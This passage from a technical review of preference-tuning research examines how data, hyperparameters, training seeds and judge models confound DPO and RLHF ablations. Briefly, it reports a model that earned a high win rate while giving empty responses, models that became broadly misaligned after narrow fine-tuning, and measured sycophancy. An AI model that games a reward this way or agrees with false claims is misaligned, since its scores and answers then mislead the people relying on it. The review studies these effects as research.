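Wang and colleagues argue that each dataset should be judged at its own best hyperparameters, because a team that adopts a dataset will tune them for it anyway. A dataset that looks worse than another when both use the same hyperparameters may be better after tuning, and the team cares about the tuned results.

Some preference-tuning studies already work this way. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares 21 preference datasets and tunes each over three learning rates and two values of β. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) fixes training at 1,000 updates, sweeps the learning rate and β, and selects the settings on a separate set of evaluations. *Olmo 3* (2025) tunes the number of preference pairs together with the learning rate, and reports that performance improved with more pairs up to a point that depended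 on the task, then declined. When dataset size is tuned too, a dataset's best result may come from training on only part of it.

Tuning introduces its own bias, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If nine configurations are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will average about 1.5 points above the true value. A dataset with more configurations to choose from therefore has an unfair advantage, so every dataset needs the same tuning budget. Retraining the winning configuration with a new seed and scoring it on fresh evaluations would remove the bias.

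Tuning hyperparameters on a smaller model to save money is risky. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best configuration at 1.7 billion parameters had a regret of 0.997 at 4 billion. Short runs of the full-size model were more useful. After about 30% of training on the Dolci data, the ranking of configurations had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size.

### Which comparison answers which question?

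Tuning the settings separately for each dataset is the better choice for a team that is deciding which dataset to adopt and can tune its settings afterwards. A team that has to keep its current settings should compare the datasets at those settings.

A shared configuration is usually better for explaining why a behavior changed, because tuning separately for each dataset reintroduces confounding. Suppose the team in the four-run example tunes β for general quality and settles on 0.05 for the old data and 0.1 for the new. The rates of agreement with false claims are then 64.9% and 83.4%, a difference of only 18.5 points, although the new data add at least 34 points at either β. If tuning instead selects 0.1 for the old data and 0.05 for the new, the team repeats its original confounded comparison.

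The 18.5-point figure is still meaningful because it measures the effect of adopting the new data and then retuning, which is what users of the new model would experience. But it isn't the effect of the data at any fixed β, and a report that gives only this figure will understate how strongly the new data push the model toward agreement.

Training models on every dataset with the same grid of configurations allows both kinds of comparison. Each cell of the grid compares the datasets at shared settings, the best cell for each dataset gives the tuned comparison, and the whole grid shows whether the ranking ever reverses. This takes more compute than a single comparison but is feasible for models of moderate size. Mahadik and colleagues' nine UltraFeedback runs at 4 billion parameters took 72 hours of H100 GPU time to train and another 112 to evaluate.

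## What do published ablations vary, and what do they leave tied together?

Few teams can afford to train on every dataset with every configuration, so most published ablations compare a handful of runs that differ, as far as possible, in one respect. To judge what such a comparison supports, a reader needs to know what else differed between the runs and how the researchers chose the settings they held fixed. For example, runs that use different datasets often differ in the number of updates too.

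### More data usually means more updates

The number of updates equals pairs × epochs ÷ batch size, so if the number of pairs changes, at least one of the other three quantities has to change with it. Suppose a run uses 10,000 pairs for four epochs with a batch size of 100. A team that quadruples the dataset has three simple options:

| | Pairs | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
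| **Original run** | 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| **Same epochs and batch size** | 40,000 | 4 | 100 | 1,600 |
| **Same batch size and updates** | 40,000 | 1 | 100 | 400 |
| **Same epochs and updates** | 40,000 | 4 | 400 | 400 |

None of these options changes only the amount of data. With 1,600 updates, the model can move further from the reference model even if the new pairs add no information. With one epoch, it sees each pair once instead of four times. With a batch size of 400, each update averages over more pairs, which makes the gradient less noisy and may require a different learning rate.

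*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* changed dataset size and the number of updates together in its supervised runs. It trained GPT-2 to recognize whether two questions mean the same thing, using either 28,300 or 283,000 labeled examples and training for about 15 minutes on each dataset. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives, was 86.2 with the larger dataset and 82.3 with the smaller one. But at a batch size of 128, the larger dataset also got about 4,400 updates and the smaller one about 2,200, so the extra updates may explain some of the gap.

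Another run trained on the smaller dataset for 20 epochs, which also gives about 4,400 updates, and reached only about 82.9. Most of the larger dataset's lead therefore remains when the number of updates is equal, and probably comes from its greater variety. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reward models gained from four times as much data but not from four times as many epochs.

The same study's DPO runs on Shakespeare's sonnets are harder to interpret. With 65 pairs, the model's score peaked at epoch 4, after about 32 updates. With 325 pairs built from the same 65 prompts, no epoch improved on the SFT model. The paper's explanation is the repetition of a narrow set of prompts. However, one epoch on 325 pairs takes about 41 updates at a batch size of 8, so the first checkpoint already had more updates than the 65-pair run had at its peak. Too much training could therefore explain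 the result equally well. The 65-pair run's gain over the SFT model was also no larger than the typical variation between random samples from the SFT model.

### Ranking the parts of a recipe

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ranked four parts of a preference-tuning recipe by how much each improved performance. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter SFT model, and scored the tuned models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. They found that better preference data helped most, followed by using PPO instead of DPO, then a better reward model, and finally extra prompts for PPO training.

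The figures behind this ranking don't all use the same baseline. The headline gain from data, up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness, is the improvement of the best preference-tuned models over the SFT model. The gain from PPO, up to 2.5 points in math and 1.2 in general domains, is its improvement over DPO on the same data.

The choice of dataset still ranks above the choice of algorithm when both are measured by the average score over all six categories. With DPO, the best of the 14 datasets scored 61.0, which was 3.8 points above the median dataset. PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points over five datasets. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data added 0.6 points, though it added 5 points on a math benchmark. Extra prompts helped only when they targeted a particular skill, such as math.

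This order depends on how different the alternatives are, which was Lewontin's objection to analysis of variance. Some of the 14 datasets made the model worse than the SFT model. The two best datasets are versions of UltraFeedback with different labels, and they differ by only 0.7 points, the same as PPO's average advantage over DPO.

The 14 datasets also ranged from 6,949 pairs to 500,000. At the same number of epochs and the same batch size, the largest would get 72 times as many updates as the smallest. Ivison and colleagues partly resolved this when they compared PPO with DPO, because they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. Putting their two sets of DPO results side by side shows what changed:

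| Dataset (full size) | Average, full | Average, 60,908 pairs | Truthfulness, full | Truthfulness, 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UltraFeedback** (60,908) | 61.0 | 61.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| **Nectar** (180,099) | 59.2 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| **HH-RLHF** (158,530) | 58.1 | 57.8 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| **StackExchange** (500,000) | 57.8 | 56.7 | 67.4 | 56.2 |

The order of the four averages stays the same, so UltraFeedback's lead isn't due to its size. The SFT model scored 56.6 on truthfulness. Training on the full StackExchange data raised that score by 10.8 points, but training on the smaller sample left it almost unchanged, so the full-size run alone could lead a reader to credit the gain to StackExchange's content. Cutting the dataset reduced the variety of pairs and, unless the epochs or batch size changed, also the number of updates, so the comparison can't show which of these the improvement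 depended on.

The algorithm comparison tests both PPO and DPO on each of five datasets, so it can show whether the algorithm's effect depends on the dataset. PPO's advantage over DPO in the overall average ranged from 0.1 points on HH-RLHF to 1.2 on UltraFeedback. For truthfulness, PPO scored 8.0 points lower than DPO on Nectar but 2.2 points higher on UltraFeedback.

The ranking omits β and the learning rate, so it can't show whether data matter more than hyperparameters, though Ivison and colleagues report that tuning β was important for performance. Researchers running a large comparison can tune the settings on one or two pilot datasets and reuse them for the rest. This saves a great deal of compute, but it favors the pilot datasets and any others that need similar settings.

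### One factor at a time

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) varied β and the dataset one at a time, holding the other fixed. They trained Llama models on HH-RLHF and scored the responses with a separate reward model. The SFT model scored 0.532.

| | Full HH-RLHF, β = 0.05 | Full HH-RLHF, β = 0.1 | Full HH-RLHF, β = 0.2 | Helpfulness subset, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
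| **DPO** | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 | 0.544 |
| **PPO** | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 | 0.602 |

For DPO, switching to the smaller dataset lowered the score by about 0.07, five times the spread across the three values of β. For PPO, the two effects were closer, at 0.116 and 0.091. So it is fair to say that data mattered more than β in the DPO runs, but only for this pair of datasets and this fourfold range of β.

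Both tests use the run with the full dataset and β = 0.1, and nobody trained on the subset at any other β, so the design gives no information about how data and β interact. PPO lost much of its gain on the full data when β rose to 0.2, but the loss on the subset could be larger, smaller or absent.

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop after the change of dataset to narrower coverage, since the subset contains only comparisons about helpfulness. The subset also contains fewer pairs, so two epochs of DPO would give fewer updates unless the batch size also fell. The batch size may have changed, because they tried several for DPO and reported the best result. Their results also list the default DPO run twice, with scores of 0.611 and 0.615. That gap is twice the difference between β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, so those two settings are effectively tied.

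An ablation that adds components in sequence has a different weakness: as in the four-run example, the credit each component gets depends on the order. On the easiest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, basic PPO solved 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages (estimates of how much better a response is than expected) raised this to 38.1%, then a larger batch size raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. Normalization gave the largest gain in this order, but the larger batch might have received much of the credit had it been added first.

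Xu and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, seems to vary the reference model and the data along with the algorithm. They report that a Llama 2 model gave safe responses 99.5% of the time after PPO and 95.8% after DPO, and that PPO also made it more helpful. The DPO figures are identical to those of a run that started from a safety-tuned SFT model and left out every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. The PPO figures match those of a run that started from an ordinary SFT model and used all the pairs.

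Their other results allow a fairer test. With all the pairs, the safety rates were:

| | Ordinary SFT model | Safety-tuned SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| **DPO** | 55.4% | 71.8% |
| **PPO** | 99.5% | 99.6% |

PPO was also more helpful from both starting points, so the conclusion still stands, and the mismatched comparison understated PPO's lead in safety. In the table, the reference model also matters far more for DPO than for PPO, at least on a measure where PPO is already close to 100%.

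### Sweeping one setting, then the other

The DPO experiments in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* tuned two hyperparameters in turn. They first tried three learning rates at β = 0.2 and chose the lowest, $5\times10^{-6}$. They then tried three values of β at that rate and kept 0.2. This takes five runs instead of the nine in a full grid. These invented scores show what it can miss:

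| | Low learning rate | Medium learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.1** | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| **β = 0.2** | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| **β = 0.5** | 80 | 82 | 84 |

With β at 0.2, the low learning rate scores best in the first sweep. At that learning rate, β = 0.2 scores best in the second sweep, with 81. The best configuration scores 84 but is never tested, because reaching it requires changing both settings. This pattern is plausible for DPO, where β matters more once a higher learning rate has widened the margins.

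The differences in the sweeps were modest, so the choice of settings probably had little effect on the final model's accuracy. But the best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so an even lower rate might have done better. The DPO loss printed in the paper also omits the reference model. If the code omits it too, β only scales the preference signal and isn't a KL coefficient, and the result is little help in deciding how strongly to keep a model near its reference.

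### Changing only the responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, avoided the problem of dataset size by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the responses. They scored five responses to each prompt with a reward model, ranked them, and built datasets with different combinations of chosen and rejected responses. All DPO runs used an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, a β of 0.1, a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, two epochs and a batch size of 32. The results are averages over three seeds.

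With 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, every run had about 2,600 updates. The outcome here is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark:

| What varied | Average reward score of that response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen response** (rejected always the worst) | −4.90, −4.18, −3.22, −0.93 | 25.8%, 26.7%, 30.9%, 36.5% |
| **Rejected response** (chosen always the best) | −3.22, −4.18, −4.90, −8.54 | 33.6%, 34.2%, 34.5%, 36.5% |

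Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one raised it by only 2.9, even though the rejected response's score varied over a wider range. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

The quality gap between two responses is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, so a better chosen response also widens the gap unless the rejected one improves too. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to vary the gap separately. In their first attempt, a wider gap raised the win rate by 4.6 points in the higher-quality data, but the chosen responses in the wide-gap dataset were also slightly better. When they used the same chosen responses in both datasets, the gain fell to 1.4 points. In a second test with identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8 points.

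This is strong evidence about the data at one configuration. But Pan and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to test other values of β. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, they show that the ideal DPO model is:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that the response appears as the chosen and as the rejected one. If a response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, DPO multiplies its weight by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 at β = 0.1, but only by 2⁵ = 32 at β = 0.2. This is the earlier exact solution with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward, so β again scales the data's effect. We can't tell from the experiments whether the chosen response would still matter most at a very different β.

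The main finding may be compatible with the seemingly conflicting conclusion of Ivison and colleagues that which response is preferred matters more than the quality of the responses. If better labels pick out the better of two responses more often, they also raise the average quality of the chosen responses. Studies that vary either label quality or the quality of chosen responses will therefore usually vary both.

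### Changing the whole dataset

Djuhera and colleagues compared whole datasets, keeping the training settings fixed for each model. Seven of their eight models trained for one epoch, and all used a batch size of 128, so larger datasets meant more updates. TuluDPO, which ranked first, has roughly 270,000 pairs, or about 2,100 updates per epoch. The ORPO dataset has about 40,000 pairs, or about 310 updates per epoch. The results therefore don't show whether TuluDPO's lead came from better pairs, more pairs or longer training.

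Their own mixture, UltraMix, is a better test of content. It draws on all five datasets but has only 190,000 pairs, for about 1,500 updates. It beat TuluDPO on all eight models, for example by 56.0 to 54.0 on Llama 3.1. Longer training can't explain this, because the UltraMix models were trained for fewer updates. But the TuluDPO models may have been trained for too long at these settings, in which case a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have narrowed the gap.

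Djuhera and colleagues also adjusted UltraMix, but not TuluDPO, in response to benchmark results in this study. A first version of UltraMix with 170,000 pairs beat TuluDPO on six of the eight models but did worse on some coding and instruction-following benchmarks. They then added pairs to correct these weaknesses and evaluated the new versions on the same benchmarks, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

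The last step in that process, adding 3,000 pairs to a version with 187,000, gives a cleaner comparison. It raised the average score on every model by between 0.2 and 0.7 points. At a batch size of 128, the extra pairs add only about 23 updates per epoch, probably too few to explain the gain.

### When the settings change with the dataset

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns one preference and then another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on two objectives in sequence, such as helpfulness and then harmlessness, and tested whether the model kept the first. They did this in both orders on four datasets, with one seed, one epoch per stage, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a β of 0.3. The dataset size and the batch size varied:

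| Dataset for the second stage | Pairs | Batch size | Updates | Change in LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HelpSteer2, coherence** | 1,878 | 32 | 58 | 4.5% |
| **HelpSteer2, verbosity** | 2,229 | 32 | 69 | 5.1% |
| **HH-RLHF** | 9,000 | 32 | 281 | 9.1–9.2% |
| **PKU-SafeRLHF** | up to 9,000 | 32 | about 281 | 9.1–9.3% |
| **UltraFeedback** | 7,000 | 8 | 875 | 16.0–16.1% |

The last column gives how much the LoRA weights changed during the second stage, relative to their size after the first. The UltraFeedback run had fewer pairs than the HH-RLHF run but three times as many updates, because its batches were a quarter of the size.

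The size of the weight change seems to depend almost entirely on the number of updates. It grows roughly with the square root of that number, and it is nearly identical for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, although the two datasets changed the model's preferences by very different amounts. UltraFeedback's weight change is the largest, but that isn't evidence that its objectives change a model the most, and Bhandari and colleagues don't claim that it is. They use the weights to argue that the second stage doesn't reverse the first, which depends on the direction of the change and not its size.

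They do make two other comparisons across datasets. One is between HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using the same settings for both. After training on harmlessness, the average reward margin (β times the margin Δ defined earlier) was 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF but only 0.9 on HH-RLHF. Subsequent training on helpfulness raised the PKU-SafeRLHF margin to 16.9 and lowered the HH-RLHF margin to 0.7. They attribute this to a much stronger safety signal in PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe response. Because the settings were the same and the difference is so large, the data are the most likely explanation, even with one seed.

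The other comparison is between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness weakened the model's earlier preference for helpful responses, especially where that preference had been strongest. On UltraFeedback, training for honesty strengthened the model's earlier preference for responses that follow instructions, again mostly where it had been strongest. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the two objectives are compatible, but batch size and the number of updates also differed between the two datasets.

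The first-stage results suggest that they are right about the direction. After training on instruction following alone, the UltraFeedback model favored the honest response more than the base model did in 84.3% of pairs. After training on helpfulness alone, the HH-RLHF model favored the harmless response more than the base model did in only 41.1% of pairs, below the neutral 50%. More updates would probably enlarge these effects rather than reverse them. The sizes of the effects are less reliable, because UltraFeedback's larger gains could partly come from three times as many updates.

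### How serious are these problems?

The main defense of current practice is that varying data and hyperparameters together takes too much compute. Pan and colleagues report about 10 seconds per training step on a server with eight GPUs. If a step is one update, each UltraFeedback run takes about seven hours. Their comparison of chosen and rejected responses needed seven datasets and three seeds, or roughly 150 hours. Crossing these with two values of β and two learning rates would take about 600 hours, or 25 days, before any evaluation. Many academic groups would have to give up something else, such as the repeated seeds or the second set of prompts. Djuhera and colleagues also say that the compute required is a major reason systematic comparisons of datasets are scarce.

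Fixed settings also make studies easier to compare. Djuhera and colleagues complain that earlier work evaluated datasets with different models and hyperparameters, so nobody could tell which were better.

Finally, some effects are large and consistent enough that the choice of settings is unlikely to explain them. Pan and colleagues repeated their test on Open Assistant 2, where 4,603 prompts gave only about 290 updates, a ninth as many as on UltraFeedback. Improving the chosen responses again helped more than worsening the rejected ones, raising the win rate by 5.7 points. UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO held across models trained with learning rates that differed by a factor of five. These results don't depend on one exact training recipe, although neither comparison was designed to test hyperparameters.

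This defense is much weaker for small differences, because the best settings varied so much between datasets in the runs by Mahadik and colleagues. It is also weaker for claims about whether data or hyperparameters matter more. Supporting such a claim would require crossing several datasets with several values of β and the learning rate, and none of the dataset comparisons described here did that.

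| Study | What varied | What else changed | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Dataset, algorithm, reward model, prompts | Dataset size in the main comparison | UltraFeedback leads at equal size; no ranking of data against β or learning rate |
| Xu and colleagues | β on one dataset; dataset at one β | Number of pairs and possibly batch size | Each effect near the default settings, but not the interaction |
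| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | Learning rate at one β, then β at one learning rate | Nothing within each sweep | Small effects in five of nine configurations, on one task |
| Pan and colleagues | Quality of chosen and rejected responses | The quality gap, which they then tested separately | Chosen responses matter more at β = 0.1 |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Whole dataset, on eight models | Dataset size and number of updates | UltraMix beats TuluDPO at the shared settings |
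| Bhandari and colleagues | Dataset and order of objectives | Batch size and updates on some datasets | Forgetting differs between HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF at equal settings |

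## How much do results vary when nothing is changed?

Training the same recipe twice with different seeds produces two models with different scores, and the usual size of that difference limits what an ablation can detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured it after spending weeks comparing datasets and recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek. They ran one recipe three times and changed only the seed, which set the data order and the initial LoRA weights. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. That 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

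The usual error bar for a test of this size is ±3.4 points, which reflects only the choice of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice as large, but the comparison is loose because it sets a range against a margin of error. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. The standard deviation across their seeds was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

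### What does an error bar cover?

A score can change for several reasons even if the data and hyperparameters stay the same:

| Source of noise | How to observe it | What reduces it | Does a typical error bar include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training seed** | Train again with a new seed | More training runs | No |
| **Sample of questions** | Test on new questions | More questions | Yes |
| **The model's own sampling** | Answer the same questions again | More answers per question | Often, combined with the questions |
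| **Choice of judge or benchmark** | Score the same answers with another judge | More judges or benchmarks | No |

Messing (2026) surveyed ten benchmarks in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish intervals that account for the sampling of questions, but none of the ten isolates the noise due to prompt wording or temperature.

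### Noise from questions and answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here $A$ is the score on question $x$ for one random answer, and ε is the randomness in that answer. The first term, the data noise, measures how much the model's average score differs between questions. The second, the prediction noise, measures how much its score varies between answers to the same question. Dividing the total by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the benchmark score.

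Comparing two models question by question on the same test removes much of the data noise, because both tend to fail on the hard questions. Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 problems. If the models solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. A paired comparison needs 8 points, or 2–4 if results are also averaged over many answers to each problem. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons.

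Wang's tests measured correctness, so the results may not apply to sycophancy or refusal. But *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusals also vary between samples, with models switching between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

Testing on more questions and sampling more answers doesn't remove training noise, because a seed can shift the answers to many questions together. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, saw this in a speech recognition model. When they expanded a test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the error bar became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across training seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

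### Noise from the judge

A judge model can give different verdicts on identical inputs even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each and found that between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. For the main judge, these flips mostly averaged out, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it.

Switching judges had a larger effect. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to be better. The main judge confirmed 12 of these orderings in every rerun, but only 8 held up under every judge. On a safety benchmark with three judges, Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance in the average score to differences between judges and another 16.7% to their disagreements over particular responses. In his safety and political ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small.

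Using one judge throughout an ablation cancels some of this noise, because a judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't affect the differences between them. But if the new data make answers longer and the judge favors long answers, the measured effect of the data depends on the judge. The choice of benchmark can also change the measured effect, as the conflicting chat and static results from Mahadik and colleagues showed.

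### Training seeds compared with a training setting

Ginjala and colleagues tested every combination of seed and one training setting, a design that a study of preference tuning could also use. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter speech model at three levels of audio compression, with three seeds at each level, and measured gaps in error rate between demographic groups. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3%. For the gap between genders, compression accounted for 87.5% and the seed for 9.4%.

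Six runs that differed only in seed had error rates within 0.04 points of one another on speech similar to the training data. On the ethnic group with the highest error rate, they spanned 4.68 points, while the usual error bar for one run was 1.76 points wide. A standard validation test would have missed this variation. The seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 outcomes when the training data was 460 hours of speech, but in only 6 of 30 with a larger and more varied set of 960 hours.

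### How much do DPO and RLHF runs vary?

The Greek and speech studies didn't use preference tuning, and few studies have measured seed noise in DPO or RLHF. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), has the most detailed figures. They compared two ways of choosing pairs for online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge labels them. They used models of up to 7 billion parameters and ran every combination of task, judge, model and selection method with three seeds.

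Across their 54 combinations, the median standard deviation of the win rate was 2.7 points. The standard deviation was 3 points or less in 32 combinations but more than 20 in six, where some runs went badly wrong. One Llama model trained against a weak reward model had an average win rate of 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, which is what two runs near 96% and one near 29% would give. A Gemma model trained against another reward model had a win rate above 70% even though it ended up giving only empty responses.

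DPO on a fixed dataset may vary less, because the pairs don't depend on what the model writes. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that DPO generally made its models less sensitive to the seed. Small test sets can make this variation hard to measure. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), two DPO runs of one recipe correctly ranked 65% and 74% of held-out pairs. But with only about 190 pairs, the standard error of that difference is nearly 5 points, treating the two runs' results as independent, and the second run also used a different sample of training data.

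In RLHF, results also vary with the reward model's random seed. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that differed only in their seeds for pretraining or fine-tuning. The reward models performed similarly on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, and tuned models took on the preferences of whichever reward model had trained them. A team that repeats only the PPO stage with the same reward model will therefore underestimate how much results vary across the full training process.

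A single run can also be misleading in other reinforcement learning studies. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. Three runs with a reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own because the test accounted only for evaluation noise, but the sign changed with the seed.

### The noise depends on the outcome and the settings

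Training noise is sometimes small. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and found standard deviations below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7–1.0 at 7 billion. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the standard deviation across training seeds was 0.3 points, less than the 0.7–1.2 from retesting the same models on a 30-question test.

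The same runs can be stable on one measure and unstable on another. All three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models reasoned in Greek, but the share of responses without the required answer line was 10%, 41% and 3%. In *QLPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across seeds, but its average response length had a standard deviation of about 1,100 tokens, or 12% of the mean. So a team can't use the noise in a general benchmark to judge a change in sycophancy.

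Data and hyperparameters can also change how much results vary between seeds. In pretraining runs, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found up to three times as much variation between seeds at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in a supervised dataset and trained Llama 2 on it with three seeds. Performance did not drop in one run, fell 11% in another and collapsed in the third.

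### Standard errors for main effects and interactions

Suppose the team in the four-run example trains $n$ models in each of the four cells, and scores within a cell vary with standard deviation σ. Each cell average then has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction is a difference of differences, so it adds and subtracts all four averages and has a variance of 4σ²/n. A main effect is half of such a sum, which divides the variance by four. The standard errors are:

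$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{main}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. Using Yates's halved definition doesn't help, because it halves both the interaction and its standard error.

In the example, the main effects were 38.5 points for the data and 20.0 for β, and the interaction was −8.8. If σ is 3 points, close to the median in the online DPO runs, the precision is:

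| Runs per cell | Total runs | Standard error, main effect | Standard error, interaction | Size of the interaction in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 32 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

One run per cell is enough to detect both main effects, which are about 13 and 7 standard errors from zero, but not the interaction. The interaction would reach significance at the 5% level only 31% of the time, and its estimate would have the wrong sign 7% of the time. Any significant estimate would be at least 11.8 points, which exaggerates the true value. Four runs per cell would raise the chance of detecting the interaction to about 83%.

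These figures treat σ as known. With one run per cell, the experiment gives no separate estimate of σ, because any departure from additive effects could be interaction or noise. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their grid. Four runs per cell allow an estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

The formulas also assume that σ is the same in every cell. If σ were 9 points for the new data at low β and 3 elsewhere, the standard error of the interaction with 16 runs would be 5.2 points instead of 3.0, and the interaction would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero. σ is usually smaller when the rate is close to a limit, for example at 99%.

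### What can a single-seed ablation show?

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2, so it must exceed about 2.8σ to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is 1.4 points if σ is 0.5, 8.3 points if σ is 3, and 12.2 points if σ is 4.4. An ablation with one seed can establish an effect well above the threshold if similar runs give a reasonable estimate of σ. The direction of a large effect is often reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuned models for each base model and dataset gave different harmfulness scores, but fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case.

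Consistent results across many single runs can also establish a smaller effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one accuracy difference that survived their check. It was only 6.9 points, but it came from 15 separately trained models, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. When Djuhera and colleagues added 3,000 pairs to their mixture, scores rose for all eight models. If the pairs had no effect, all eight would improve by chance about once in 256 tries, although this calculation ignores any selection of the pairs based on earlier benchmark results.

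Selecting the best seed inflates scores in the same way as selecting the best configuration. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports training SFT models with several seeds and releasing the best single run at each size. That makes sense for a release, but the best of three runs averages about 0.85σ above the typical run, or 2.5 points if σ is 3.

A single-seed ablation can't show that a change has no effect. If σ is 3 and two runs have the same score, the true difference could still be as much as 8 points in either direction. A single seed can also miss an occasional failure. If one run in three collapses, a single run looks normal two times out of three, and three runs all look normal about 30% of the time. This matters for behaviors that appear only with some seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code, and only two became broadly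 misaligned consistently across seeds.

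## Which behaviors have been traced to data, and which to training settings?

In experiments on survey opinions, the labels determined which side a model took, and the training method affected how strongly it favored that side. Longer answers came mainly from reward models that favor length, and a stronger KL penalty sometimes limited the increase. One group of researchers attributes the loss of diversity to labelers' tastes and another to the KL-regularized objective, but both explanations correspond to parts of a single formula. For agreement with false claims, the main result is still the theory described earlier, in which the labels determine the direction of the change and β determines its size.

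### Expressed values

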